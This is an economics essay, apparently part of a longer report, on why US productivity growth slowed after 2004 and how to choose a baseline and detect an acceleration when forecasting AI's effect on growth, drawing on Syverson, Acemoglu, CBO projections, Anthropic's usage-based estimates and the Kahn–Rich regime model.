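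The exercise is weakest on software. Software and specialised equipment made up 68 percent of IT investment after 2004, and Byrne and colleagues had to rely partly on judgement to correct the prices of both. They therefore also tested a case in which software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than reported, but only after 2004. This raised labour productivity growth by only 0.1 percentage points.

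Free services make little difference either, at least to output that people pay for. One proposal would count them, along with free television and print media, as household consumption and value them at what they cost to produce. That would raise the level of GDP by about 0.5 percent but add less than 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The largest estimate, about 0.3 points of growth a year, comes from valuing the time people spend online. Byrne and colleagues argue that these gains don't belong in business productivity. GDP includes the football that a parent buys, but not the enjoyment of playing with it. Even if GDP did include such gains, 0.3 points would be only a sixth of the slowdown.

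The industry data also count against mismeasurement. Growth slowed most in trade, manufacturing and other industries with relatively good figures, whereas mismeasurement should have lowered measured growth mainly in industries whose output is hard to measure, such as health care. A shift towards badly measured services doesn't explain the slowdown either. When Byrne and colleagues held each industry's share of output at its 1987 level, their estimate of TFP growth hardly changed.

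### Looking for the missing trillions

Syverson approached the problem from the other end, by asking how much output the statistics would have to be missing. Labour productivity grew by 0.711 percent a quarter in 1995–2004 and 0.330 percent a quarter from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. If growth had not slowed, output after 43 quarters would have been higher by a factor of

1.00381⁴³ = 1.178,

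or 17.8 percent. Applied to the whole of GDP, that is $3.2 trillion a year. Productivity growth slowed a little less in the economy as a whole than in the nonfarm business sector, so Syverson used a more cautious figure of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 for every person in the country. The sum grows as the slowdown continues. By 2018 Syverson put it at $4 trillion, or about $12,000 a person, in an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018).

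Syverson then looked for this output in four places.

*Other countries.* Labour productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data, from an average of 2.6 percent a year to 1.4 percent. If uncounted digital output were the reason, growth should have slowed most in countries that make or use the most digital technology. Syverson found no relationship between the size of a country's slowdown and either the share of households with broadband or the share of IT industries in its economy.

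*The value of the internet to its users.* Several economists have estimated how much more broadband is worth to people than they pay for it. Updated to 2015, most of these estimates range from $17 billion to $132 billion, at most 5 percent of the missing output. The largest estimate by far is based on the value of people's time, using a method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow. Syverson valued all leisure, almost 11 hours a day, at the average after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour. Adding ordinary income gives $128,400 a person. By this method, the internet is worth up to 3 percent of that, or $3,850 for each person with broadband. After subtracting the gains people already had in 2004, the total is $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output.

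The real output of industries that make digital products, including computer makers, software firms, telecoms and media, grew by about $545 billion, or 64 percent, between 2004 and 2015. To account for the missing $2.7 trillion as well, their output would have had to nearly quintuple.

*National income.* Every dollar of output is also somebody's income, so if firms paid workers to make things that the firms then gave away, measured income should exceed measured output. Income has exceeded output since 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP. But the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

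None of these four tests is conclusive on its own, as Syverson acknowledges. For instance, estimates of the internet's value can't include products that don't need the internet. But all four are evidence against the mismeasurement explanation, and the shortfalls are so large that moderate errors in the estimates wouldn't change that conclusion. Other economists have mostly agreed. In a poll by the Kent Clark Center, Daron Acemoglu saw no compelling evidence that mismeasurement had become worse, and David Autor thought it very unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown.

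The comparison of countries is also a problem for the IT explanation. If growth slowed because the gains from IT ran out, it should have slowed most in the places that relied on IT most. Syverson found no such pattern across countries, and Roberto Cardarelli and Lusine Lusinyan found that the TFP slowdown in a US state was unrelated to how much IT its businesses made or used. Supporters of the IT explanation can reply that household broadband is a poor guide to how businesses use computers, and that supply chains spread the gains widely. Still, the evidence for a faded IT boom comes mostly from timing and industry data, and comparisons between places add little to it.

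### The productivity J-curve

Syverson later helped develop a subtler measurement argument in *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021). The paper starts from the observation that a technology such as computing is of little use until firms have trained their staff and redesigned their work around it. Statisticians record the effort this takes as a cost, but they don't record the know-how it creates.

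Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. It buys a new computer system and proceeds as follows:

1. For three years, 10 of the workers stop making goods and work out how to use the system. Sales fall from $10 million to $9 million. Measured output per worker falls by 10 percent, but the firm is also building know-how worth $1 million a year, so true output hasn't changed.
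2. In the fourth year, the 10 workers go back to making goods. The firm now has know-how worth $3 million. If this earns a return of 20 percent, it adds $0.6 million a year, and sales rise to $10.6 million.

| | Before | Years 1–3 | Year 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, $ million | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| Know-how built each year, $ million | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker, $ | 100,000 | 90,000 | 106,000 |
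| True output per worker, $ | 100,000 | 100,000 | 106,000 |
| Measured TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 90 | 106 |
| True TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, in the shape of a J. Measured TFP is too low while the firm builds its know-how and too high once that know-how raises output. True TFP doesn't change in this example, because the extra $0.6 million is the return on an unmeasured investment. Between the third and fourth years, measured output per worker rises by almost 18 percent, although the true increase is 6 percent.

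Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the know-how that goes with computers and software would have made the level of US TFP about 16 percent higher by the end of 2017. The Cleveland Fed concludes that, if they are right, much of the apparent slowdown of the past twenty years could be an error in measured output.

The 16 percent gap alone doesn't show that the J-curve explains the slowdown. If the gap had opened at a steady pace since 1995, correcting for it would add about 0.7 points to growth every year, both before and after 2005, and the slowdown would be the same size. The J-curve explains a slowdown only if firms greatly increased their uncounted investment just as measured growth fell.

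The available data on intangible spending suggest the opposite. The series that Byrne and colleagues used covers training, design, branding, organisational change and new financial products. Adding this spending to output raised labour productivity growth by 0.11 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 and lowered it by 0.01 points in 2004–14, so this kind of investment was growing quickly during the boom and slowly afterwards. Spending data may miss know-how that workers build up on the job. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson try to capture this know-how using firms' stock market valuations, but share prices also reflect market power and investors' moods.

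The J-curve is therefore more useful as a warning about how to read productivity figures when a new technology arrives than as an explanation for the years after 2005. Some economists apply it to AI and argue that the dip is already over.

### Comparing the explanations across countries

Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022), in *Why is productivity slowing down?*, compared the main explanations for five countries.

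| Labour productivity growth, percent a year | 1996–2005 | 2006–2017 | Slowdown, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.65 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Germany | 1.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Japan | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| United Kingdom | 2.21 | 0.45 | 1.75 |
| United States | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

(The periods for Japan and the United States differ slightly, and rounding affects some of the differences.)

A good explanation has to be big enough to account for a slowdown of about one percentage point a year, has to have started by the time growth slowed, and has to apply to many countries. Every popular explanation has trouble with at least one of these requirements. The financial crisis came too late to have started the US slowdown. The population ages and new ideas become harder to find too gradually to produce a break in the mid-2000s. A change in one country's labour laws can't explain why growth slowed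 almost everywhere. Mismeasurement is too small to account for the slowdown.

Goldin and colleagues therefore combine several causes. For the United States, they attribute 0.21 points of the 1.61-point slowdown (13 percent) to mismeasurement and 44 percent to slower growth in capital per worker. Slower growth in international trade may have contributed another 13 percent, though they consider this figure very uncertain. They also calculate that about half of the TFP slowdown occurred because the economy became worse at directing workers and capital to the firms that would use them best. That estimate depends on how much firms charge above their costs, which is hard to measure.

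These shares come from separate calculations, so they don't add up to a complete account. For example, trade and the allocation of resources both affect TFP, so their shares may partly overlap. The 44 percent for capital depends on the standard growth accounting formula. With the rearranged formula, Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic attribute none of the slowdown to capital.

The 13 percent attributed to mismeasurement seems about right, and Syverson's data allow a rough check. The official price index for nonfarm business output rose slightly faster after 2004 than before. If all of that acceleration were measurement error, it would account for about an eighth of the slowdown.

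### Which observations separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about several things that economists can observe.

| Observation | Faded IT boom | Crisis damage | Growing mismeasurement | US evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When TFP growth slowed | Mid-2000s | 2008 or later | When the error began to grow | Mid-2000s |
| Where it slowed most | Makers and heavy users of IT | Firms short of credit | Industries with poor data | IT makers and users, many with good data |
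| Capital relative to output after 2007 | Steady or rising | Falling, if investment was the problem | No clear prediction | Did not fall |
| Growth after correcting the data | Still slow | Still slow | No slowdown | Still slow |

A faded IT boom fits these observations best, but some of them don't rule out additional damage from the crisis. Duval, Hong and colleagues found that firms short of credit slowed more than others, which is compatible with a general slowdown that had another cause. In Syverson's 30 countries, leaving out 2008 and 2009 reduces the average slowdown from 1.2 to 0.7 percentage points a year. The two crisis years therefore account for about 40 percent of the slowdown, which looks like a level loss on top of a slower trend.

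Later growth patterns could separate the two explanations more clearly. A rebound from delayed technology adoption should be strongest in the firms and industries that the crisis hit hardest. If the IT boom simply ended, growth should stay near its pre-boom rate until another technology raises it, and then rise first where firms use that technology.

Labour productivity grew as fast in 2007–2019 as in 1974–1995, so the slowdown only returned growth to its rate before the boom. The crisis can have lowered growth only if growth would otherwise have settled above that rate, and there would have to be a reason to expect that.

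## Choosing the growth path without AI and adding a forecast of its effect

Each explanation of the slowdown implies a different baseline for a forecast of AI's effect.

If damage from the crisis is still wearing off, the recovery to expect without AI depends on how much the crisis had lowered TFP by 2014, which could be anywhere from less than half a percent to about 5 percent. Making up a 5 percent loss over ten years would raise TFP growth by about 0.5 points a year. Firms would also add equipment as they became more productive, so labour productivity growth would rise by about 0.7 points. Making up a half-percent loss would add less than 0.1 points, too little to detect. In both cases the extra growth would stop once firms had caught up. Anyone who attributes fast growth in 2026 to this recovery also has to explain why it came so long after the recession ended in 2009.

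If a boom in information technology ran its course, the baseline without AI is the rate of labour productivity growth between booms, about 1.5 percent a year. The average since 1973 is higher, about 1.8 percent, because it includes the boom around 2000. That average is a reasonable forecast for someone with no opinion about AI. But if AI is the next boom, a forecaster who adds its full effect to 1.8 percent counts part of that effect twice.

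Whichever baseline is right, mismeasurement makes the data less informative about AI's effect unless the error is constant. If AI raises true growth by half a percentage point, but half of the benefit comes as free services that GDP leaves out, measured growth rises by only a quarter of a point. In the early part of a J-curve, measured growth could even fall.

The evidence best fits a faded IT boom, so 1.5 percent seems the best starting point for growth without AI, perhaps with a few tenths of a point added because damage from the crisis is still wearing off.

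### How much the baseline matters

The table starts output per hour at 100 and shows its level after ten years under three baseline growth rates: the rate between booms, the postwar average, and the rate during fast periods.

| Baseline, percent a year | Without AI | AI adds 0.1 points a year | AI adds 0.5 points | AI adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 116.1 | 117.2 | 121.9 | 128.0 |
| 2.2 | 124.3 | 125.5 | 130.5 | 137.0 |
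| 2.9 | 133.1 | 134.4 | 139.7 | 146.6 |

If AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to growth, output per hour is about 5 percent higher after ten years. Choosing the middle baseline instead of the lowest raises it by 7 percent, and choosing the highest instead of the lowest raises it by 15 percent. So an AI optimist who starts from 1.5 percent growth and adds half a point expects lower output per hour than a sceptic who starts from 2.2 percent and adds nothing.

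If output grew by 30 percent a year, it would reach 1,379. That is about 12 times the lowest figure without AI and 10 times the highest, so the choice of baseline hardly matters.

### Adding up the savings on tasks

Most of the low forecasts use a method that Daron Acemoglu set out in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It treats the economy as a collection of tasks and multiplies two numbers:

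long-run gain in TFP = share of GDP that AI affects × percentage saving in costs.

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, applied the method for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Tasks count as exposed if generative AI could do at least half of the work. They account for 40 percent of labour income, and Arnon assumes the same share of GDP.
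2. Only 23 percent of these tasks will be worth automating, so AI affects 0.40 × 0.23, or about 9 percent of GDP.
3. Studies of people working with AI tools find labour savings of about 25 percent on average. If labour receives, say, 60 percent of the income from these tasks, their total cost falls by 15 percent.
4. The gain in TFP is 0.09 × 0.15, or about 1.4 percent.

Arnon expects both numbers to rise over the coming decades, to about 15 percent of GDP and 40 percent labour savings. With the same labour share, the gain becomes 3.6 percent, close to the full model's projection of 3.7 percent for 2075.

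The forecast bases the timing of AI's effect on how earlier technologies such as personal computers and the internet spread. In it, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and a peak of about 0.2 in 2032. By 2035, TFP is 1.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, and growth eventually returns to within 0.04 points of its old rate. Like a level loss in reverse, AI makes the economy permanently larger but has almost no lasting effect on its growth rate.

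Acemoglu got a smaller gain, about 0.7 percent over ten years, mainly because he counted only 20 percent of GDP as exposed. He and Arnon both used task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who gave a score of 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, and left this category out. Arnon included it with a weight of 70 percent, which fits the original definition better.

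The savings figures are a bigger problem because they come from studies of tools such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early coding assistants, which were far weaker than today's models. Arnon allows for some improvement but leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on research.

The formula is also accurate only for small changes. If AI did all work for free and labour received 60 percent of income, the formula would give a gain of 60 percent. But costs would fall from 100 to 40, so the same spending would buy 2.5 times as much, a gain of 150 percent. Low forecasts made this way can't rule out very fast growth, because they assume that AI changes only a small part of the economy.

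### Official forecasts that already include AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) that real GDP will grow 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. This projection already includes an effect from AI. The CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, while an ageing population holds back the labour supply. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026) puts the AI effect at 0.1 percentage points a year. This is consistent with Bove (2026), who reports in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* that the CBO expects AI to make output 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would otherwise be.

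The CBO's path without AI is therefore about 1.7 percent a year. A forecaster who starts from 1.8 percent and adds another estimate of AI's effect counts part of that effect twice. The error is minor while the CBO's estimate of the effect is this small, but it will grow if the CBO raises that estimate.

These are forecasts of GDP, so they also aren't directly comparable with productivity growth. Bove reports that the CBO expects the population to grow by 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, half the rate it projected a year earlier. A recovery in immigration would make GDP grow faster even if AI added nothing to output per hour.

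The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) forecasts real GDP growth of 3.0 percent a year over the 11-year budget window, compared with the CBO's 1.8 percent. After ten years, the faster growth would make GDP about 12 percent higher. The gap of 1.2 points a year is twelve times the effect that the CBO attributes to AI.

Private forecasters don't expect a sharp acceleration soon. In a Bloomberg survey of up to 85 economists in August 2026, quarterly projections of annualised GDP growth stayed between 2 and 2.2 percent through the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter*. The uncertainty about growth in even a single year is much larger than most estimates of AI's effect. The CBO estimated a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 would fall between 0.5 and 3.9 percent.

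### Estimates from conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, produced a much higher estimate from records of how people use Claude. Its researchers had Claude estimate, for the tasks in 100,000 conversations, how long each took with AI and how long it would take a professional without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80 percent. The researchers weighted the savings by the time workers spend on each task and by each occupation's share of total wages, and assumed no saving on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They estimated that if the whole economy adopted the same tools over ten years, annual labour productivity growth would be 1.8 percentage points higher.

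Anthropic describes this as an exercise, not a prediction. It leaves out better models, which would raise the figure, and the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work, which would lower it. Randomised trials had found smaller savings, of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in some cases AI slowed people down. Another problem is that Claude is judging its own usefulness. In a test on 1,000 software tasks, its time estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the time actually taken, slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This supports Claude's estimates of which tasks take longer, but it is weaker support for the total time saved, because the test did not check the estimates of time with AI.

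In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with a million conversations and a million records from businesses that had connected Claude to their own software. It again estimated 1.8 points, then made two corrections. Multiplying each saving by the share of attempts in which Claude succeeded lowered the figure to 1.2 points for the conversations and 1.0 for the business records.

The other correction is for bottlenecks. Suppose a teacher spends half of the week preparing lessons and half in the classroom, and AI makes preparation ten times as fast. If every lesson needs both in fixed proportions, the time per lesson falls to 55 percent of its old level, so the teacher can give at most about 80 percent more lessons. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1, the gain stays at 1.8 points. At 0.5, where tasks are fairly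 hard to replace, the gain falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, or 0.6 to 0.8 after the correction for failures. At 1.5, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points before that correction, because people can shift towards the work that AI speeds up most.

Nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for the whole economy, so the range is wide even before allowing for slow adoption or better models. The records date from November 2025, and newer models succeed at much longer tasks.

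Anthropic notes that adding a percentage point to annual productivity growth for ten years would return it to its pace in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but this depends on the baseline. Anthropic started from 1.8 percent, the average since 2019, so the extra point gives 2.8 percent, almost the 2.9 percent of that earlier period. Starting from 1.5 percent, it gives only 2.5 percent.

The same problem affects a scenario that researchers at Yale built from a survey of economists, technologists and others. In it, productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the last decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). That is an increase of 0.7 percentage points, but it would be 1.1 points if the baseline were the 1.4 percent that Brynjolfsson used for roughly the same period. The 0.4-point gap between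 the two baselines is larger than the whole AI effect in the CBO's forecast.

The next table puts the forecasts on a common scale by converting gains in TFP into gains in output per hour. The conversion divides by two-thirds, as in the rearranged growth accounting formula.

| Forecast | Added growth in output per hour, points a year | Gain after ten years, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 1 |
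| CBO | 0.1 | 1 |
| Arnon | 0.2 | 2 |
| Anthropic, corrected for failures and bottlenecks | 0.6–0.8 | 6–8 |
| Anthropic, corrected for failures only | 1.0–1.2 | 10–12 |

These gains are all smaller than the 15 percent difference between the lowest and highest baselines. The three smallest gains are also much smaller than the 7 percent difference between the two lower baselines. If AI adds only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, economists may never be able to separate its effect from an error in the baseline.

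### The case for explosive growth

Growth of 30 percent a year would require AI to do more than make existing workers faster. Firms can double their equipment in a few decades, but they can't double the number of workers, so each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. If AI and robots could do every job, firms could build more workers too. Twice as many machines would produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. More AI systems would also do research, and their discoveries would make every machine more productive.

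Suppose machines can double their own number in five years, and each doubling brings enough new ideas to raise TFP by 20 percent. Output then rises 2.4-fold with each doubling. If the economy keeps investing the same share of output, each doubling takes a sixth less time than the last.

| Doubling of machines | Years it takes | Output growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 19 |
| Second | 4.2 | 23 |
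| Third | 3.5 | 29 |
| Fourth | 2.9 | 35 |

Growth passes 30 percent a year within about 13 years. If ideas became harder to find, each doubling could raise TFP by much less than 20 percent, but growth would still speed up as long as each doubling raised TFP at all. Without any new ideas, output would double every five years, which is about 15 percent growth a year.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed this argument and the objections to it in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought no one could be confident of it, because governments might restrict AI, production might run short of something that machines can't make, and automation might take much longer than it does in the models.

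In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh focus on whether automation will ever be complete. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually become able to do more complex ones. If the complexity of human work has a limit, machines eventually do all of it, and growth depends on how fast the economy can accumulate machines. If there is always enough work that is too complex for machines, people remain necessary and wages can keep rising.

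A few tasks that are hard to automate could stop explosive growth, although output might still rise enormously first. Suppose everything people buy requires 90 percent automatable work and 10 percent human work, in fixed proportions. If AI does the automatable work at almost no cost and all workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises tenfold and then stops growing. Growth averages 26 percent a year if that rise takes ten years, but under 5 percent if it takes fifty. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is therefore about how quickly firms can automate work and move people, as well as about what AI will eventually be able to do.

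An average forecast can hide this disagreement. If someone sees a 95 percent chance that output per hour reaches 122 in ten years and a 5 percent chance that it reaches 1,379, the average is 185. That implies growth of 6.3 percent a year, which is far from the growth rate in either outcome. The baseline matters a great deal in the likelier outcome but has almost no effect on the unlikely one, which accounts for most of the expected gain.

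### The 2 percent line since 1870

US GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. On a logarithmic chart, where growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, the path is close to straight despite two world wars, the Great Depression and several waves of technology. According to a Reuters column carried by Zawya, strategists at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, used this record in their outlook for 2026. Steam, electricity and digital technology did not produce lasting growth above 2 percent, so the strategists think it would be difficult for AI to do so. They don't rule it out, because AI might speed up research itself.

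The historical record is a good reason to doubt that growth will reach 30 percent soon, since a single year at that rate would equal 13 years of growth at the 2 percent trend. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI will add half a point or one point a year for a decade. At 2 percent a year, GDP per person rises more than 21-fold between 1870 and 2025. One extra point a year for a decade would raise its level by about 10 percent, which is only about 3 percent of the height of a log-scale chart covering that period. The difference between 1.5 and 2.9 percent productivity growth is hard to see on such a chart, but it matters a great deal to a forecaster.

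The line also already includes the effects of new technology. Electricity, engines and computers may each have kept growth near 2 percent as the gains from earlier inventions ran out. AI could likewise have a large effect without bending the line. If growth without AI would now be 1 percent and AI adds another percentage point, the line stays straight even though AI accounts for half of all growth.

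Even with AI included, the CBO expects GDP to grow by 1.8 percent a year and the population by 0.3 percent, so GDP per person would grow by about 1.5 percent a year. After ten years, GDP per person would be about 5 percent below the line for 2 percent growth.

A longer record makes the steady growth trend look less permanent. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person grew by about 0.05 percent a year between 1500 and 1820. At that rate it takes about 1,400 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. A forecast made in 1800 by extending the past trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution. People who expect AI to cause explosive growth often think it would work through a mechanism similar to the one behind that earlier acceleration. In their account, a larger population produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed still more people,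 until richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restart the process if firms can build systems that do the work of additional people. But the earlier acceleration took generations, so it isn't evidence that another would happen within a ten-year forecast.

GDP could also stay close to the line while technology speeds up. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting the growth of each product by its share of spending. Suppose people spend 20 percent of their money on things AI can make and 80 percent on housing, care and other things it can't. If output grows by 30 percent a year in the first group and 1 percent in the second, GDP grows by

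0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 1 = 6.8 percent.

As the first group becomes cheaper, people may buy far more of it and still spend less on it. Once its share has fallen to 2 percent, GDP growth is

0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.6 percent.

Neither group is growing more slowly than before. Something similar could happen even if AI could make everything people buy today, because people might spend most of their money on new products that are harder to produce.

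The smoothness of GDP is therefore weak evidence that technology advances smoothly. But GDP forecasters have to predict GDP as it is measured, and the weighting is a reason to expect measured GDP to rise less than AI's abilities do. The argument supports both radical technical change and modest measured growth.

Forecasters had expected output to return to its pre-crisis trend after the financial crisis, but it did not. This weakens the idea that the economy tends to return to its old trend. Part of the pre-crisis trend was an unusual boom, but that shows how hard it is to identify the underlying trend at the time.

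The crisis isn't much evidence for explosive growth either. The fall in productivity growth that came with it was about one percentage point, within the range of earlier slow periods, and a change of that size is little help in judging the chance of a 28-point rise. The years just before the crisis are more useful evidence for the sceptics. TFP growth had already slowed even though broadband was spreading quickly and computers kept improving, which shows that wide use of an impressive technology does not guarantee faster measured growth.

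### How an investment crash could hide an acceleration

A crash in AI investment could make growth look slow just as AI was beginning to raise productivity. According to The Business Times, Bloomberg analysts think capital spending on AI may exceed $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in 2027. The CBO's budget figures imply that US GDP is about $32 trillion, so $1.5 trillion is nearly 5 percent of it. Some of the money goes to data centres in other countries or to imported chips, which don't count as US output. Some also goes to higher prices, since Carollo and colleagues found that memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres have become more expensive.

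Suppose half of the $1.5 trillion pays for goods and services produced in the United States, and that spending then halves within a year. US output would fall by $375 billion, or about 1.2 percent of GDP. If AI had raised underlying growth from 2 to 3 percent, GDP would grow by only 1.8 percent, and the economy would seem to have slowed. This calculation leaves out the spending that households would cut as their shares lost value.

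Before a crash, forecasters can make the opposite mistake and take a boom in AI investment as proof that AI is raising productivity. Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone later uses them productively.

Labour productivity would be a better guide than GDP, because firms reduce hours when they reduce output. Encouragingly, TFP kept growing quickly until about 2004 despite the technology crash of 2000–2001 and the recession that followed, as firms found better ways to use the computers they already had. Growth in GDP per person dropped much sooner, so someone who followed only that figure could have concluded several years too early that the IT boom was over.

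If companies and data centre builders have borrowed heavily, an AI crash could resemble 2008 more than 2001, spreading to banks and other lenders as the housing crash did. Firms with good uses for AI might then be unable to pay for the software, training and reorganisation they need. The column carried by Zawya already lists growing debt among the sceptics' worries.

The estimate by Anzoategui and colleagues of how much a weak economy slows technology adoption gives a rough idea of how far a crash could delay AI's spread. If 20 percent of firms use AI intensively and the ratio of adopters to non-adopters normally grows by 30 percent a year, the share of firms using it intensively would reach about 35 percent after three years. With GDP per person 3 percent below trend, the ratio would grow by only about 19 percent a year, and the share would reach about 30 percent. Software may spread faster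 than the older industrial technologies behind this estimate. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a crash would delay some of AI's productivity gains as well as hide them in the GDP figures.

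## Testing new data for an acceleration

In the five quarters to mid-2026, US labour productivity grew at annualised rates of 4.2, 5.2, 1.6, 0.8 and 1.4 percent, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. Growth averaged 4.7 percent in the first two quarters, faster than in the boom around 2000, and 1.3 percent in the last three, slower than in the long slump after 1973. Economists looking for an effect of AI have to decide how many quarters of data they need before they can tell that the trend has changed.

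### How many quarters it takes

Suppose the trend rises by d percentage points, and growth in single quarters varies around it with a standard deviation of σ points. If the quarters are independent, the standard error of average growth over n quarters is σ/√n. For the rise to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, an economist needs

n = (2σ/d)² quarters.

Trend growth has been roughly 1.3 percent in slow periods and 3.0 percent in fast ones, so d is 1.7. If σ is 3, the wait is about 12 quarters, or three years. But 3 may be too low. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), put the standard deviation since 1947 at nearly 4 points, and found growth above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters. With σ at 4, the wait is 22 quarters. The standard deviation over the five latest quarters was only about 2, but they don't include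 a recession.

| Rise in trend growth, points a year | Wait if σ is 3 | Wait if σ is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 years | 1,600 years |
| 0.5 | 36 years | 64 years |
| 1.0 | 9 years | 16 years |
| 1.7 (from 1.3 to 3.0 percent) | 3 years | 5½ years |
| 8.7 (from 1.3 to 10 percent) | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |

The top row shows the size of effect that the CBO expects from AI. Nobody will ever confirm or refute that forecast from the national productivity figures alone. Even an acceleration of a full percentage point, which would satisfy most optimists, could take longer to confirm than the boom around 2000 lasted.

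These waits are also too short in one respect, because when the true rise equals two standard errors, the measured rise falls below that threshold half of the time. An economist would need about 25 quarters if σ is 3, and 45 if it is 4, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1.3 to 3.0 percent. The calculation also treats the old trend as known exactly, although economists disagree about whether it is 1.5 or 1.8 percent.

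Quarterly growth rates aren't independent, which can make their average more or less reliable than it would be if they were. If statisticians overestimate output in one quarter, growth looks too high in that quarter and too low in the next, so the errors partly cancel. But the business cycle can push growth up or down for several quarters in a row.

A jump to 10 percent would be obvious much sooner, though one quarter would not be quite enough evidence. Productivity often surges early in a recovery, and a single quarter at 10 percent is less than two standard deviations above the postwar average. A second such quarter outside a recovery would be very hard to explain as noise.

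Data revisions also lengthen the time needed to detect an acceleration. In September 2025, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025) gave growth of 3.3 percent for the second quarter of that year. By August 2026, the figure had been revised to 4.2 percent. The 0.9-point revision is more than half the difference between a slow trend and a fast one.

### How the Kahn–Rich model shortens the wait

Kahn and Rich's model, introduced in the first section, reduces the noise by using data on pay and household spending as well as productivity. If a rise in workers' productivity lasts, their pay should eventually rise at the same rate, and households should be able to spend more. A one-off jump in output is less likely to affect all three. *Tracking the new economy*, the technical version of their work, reports that productivity data alone provide too little evidence to identify a change of trend.

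The model works as follows:

1. It includes output per hour, real pay per hour, and real consumption divided by hours worked. It treats each as the sum of a trend common to all three, a business-cycle part and an irregular part. Hours worked, with their own trend removed, help to identify the cycle.
2. The common trend can grow at only two rates, one slow and one fast. Kahn and Rich don't choose the rates or the dates of the switches. They estimate them from the data, and the Cleveland Fed gives the rates as 1.3 and 3.0 percent.
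3. Each quarter, the model updates the probability that the economy is in the fast state. The new probability depends on the old one, on how often the economy switches states, and on how well the new figures fit each state.

A simplified calculation shows why the extra data matter. Suppose an economist starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the economy is in the fast state, ignores the possibility of further switches, and then sees growth of 3.0 percent every quarter. If σ is 4, each quarter raises the odds of the fast state by only 9 percent, compared with about 44 percent if pay and consumption data halve σ.

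| Quarters of 3.0 percent growth | Probability of fast state if σ is 4 | Probability of fast state if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 18% |
| 8 | 10% | 49% |
| 12 | 13% | 80% |
| 20 | 24% | 99% |

The three series are less independent than they look. All of them divide by hours worked, so an error in hours distorts all three in the same direction. Kahn and Rich also tried adding share prices, which should react quickly to good news about future growth, but these were so volatile that they made the estimates worse.

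The model has only two states, growth of 1.3 percent and growth of 3.0 percent, which limits what it can detect. Growth of 2.15 percent is halfway between them, so in the simplified calculation a trend at that rate would never change the probability of either state. If AI raised growth from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, even with the lower noise, an economist who started with a 5 percent probability of the fast state would need about five years to reach 50 percent, compared with two years if growth rose to 3.0 percent. The model also has no state for growth of 10 percent or more. It suits a forecaster who expects AI to repeat the computer boom, but is less useful for testing the smaller and larger effects that other forecasters expect.

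### The model's record in real time

Kahn and Rich tested the model on the data as they stood each August, before later revisions. For the acceleration that began around 1997, the probability of fast growth rose distinctly with the 1998 data, and with the 1999 data it was almost the same as the estimate made with hindsight. Most economists took much longer to recognize the acceleration. In 2000 Robert Gordon still attributed about half of it to the business cycle, and a consensus formed only when productivity held up during the 2001 recession.

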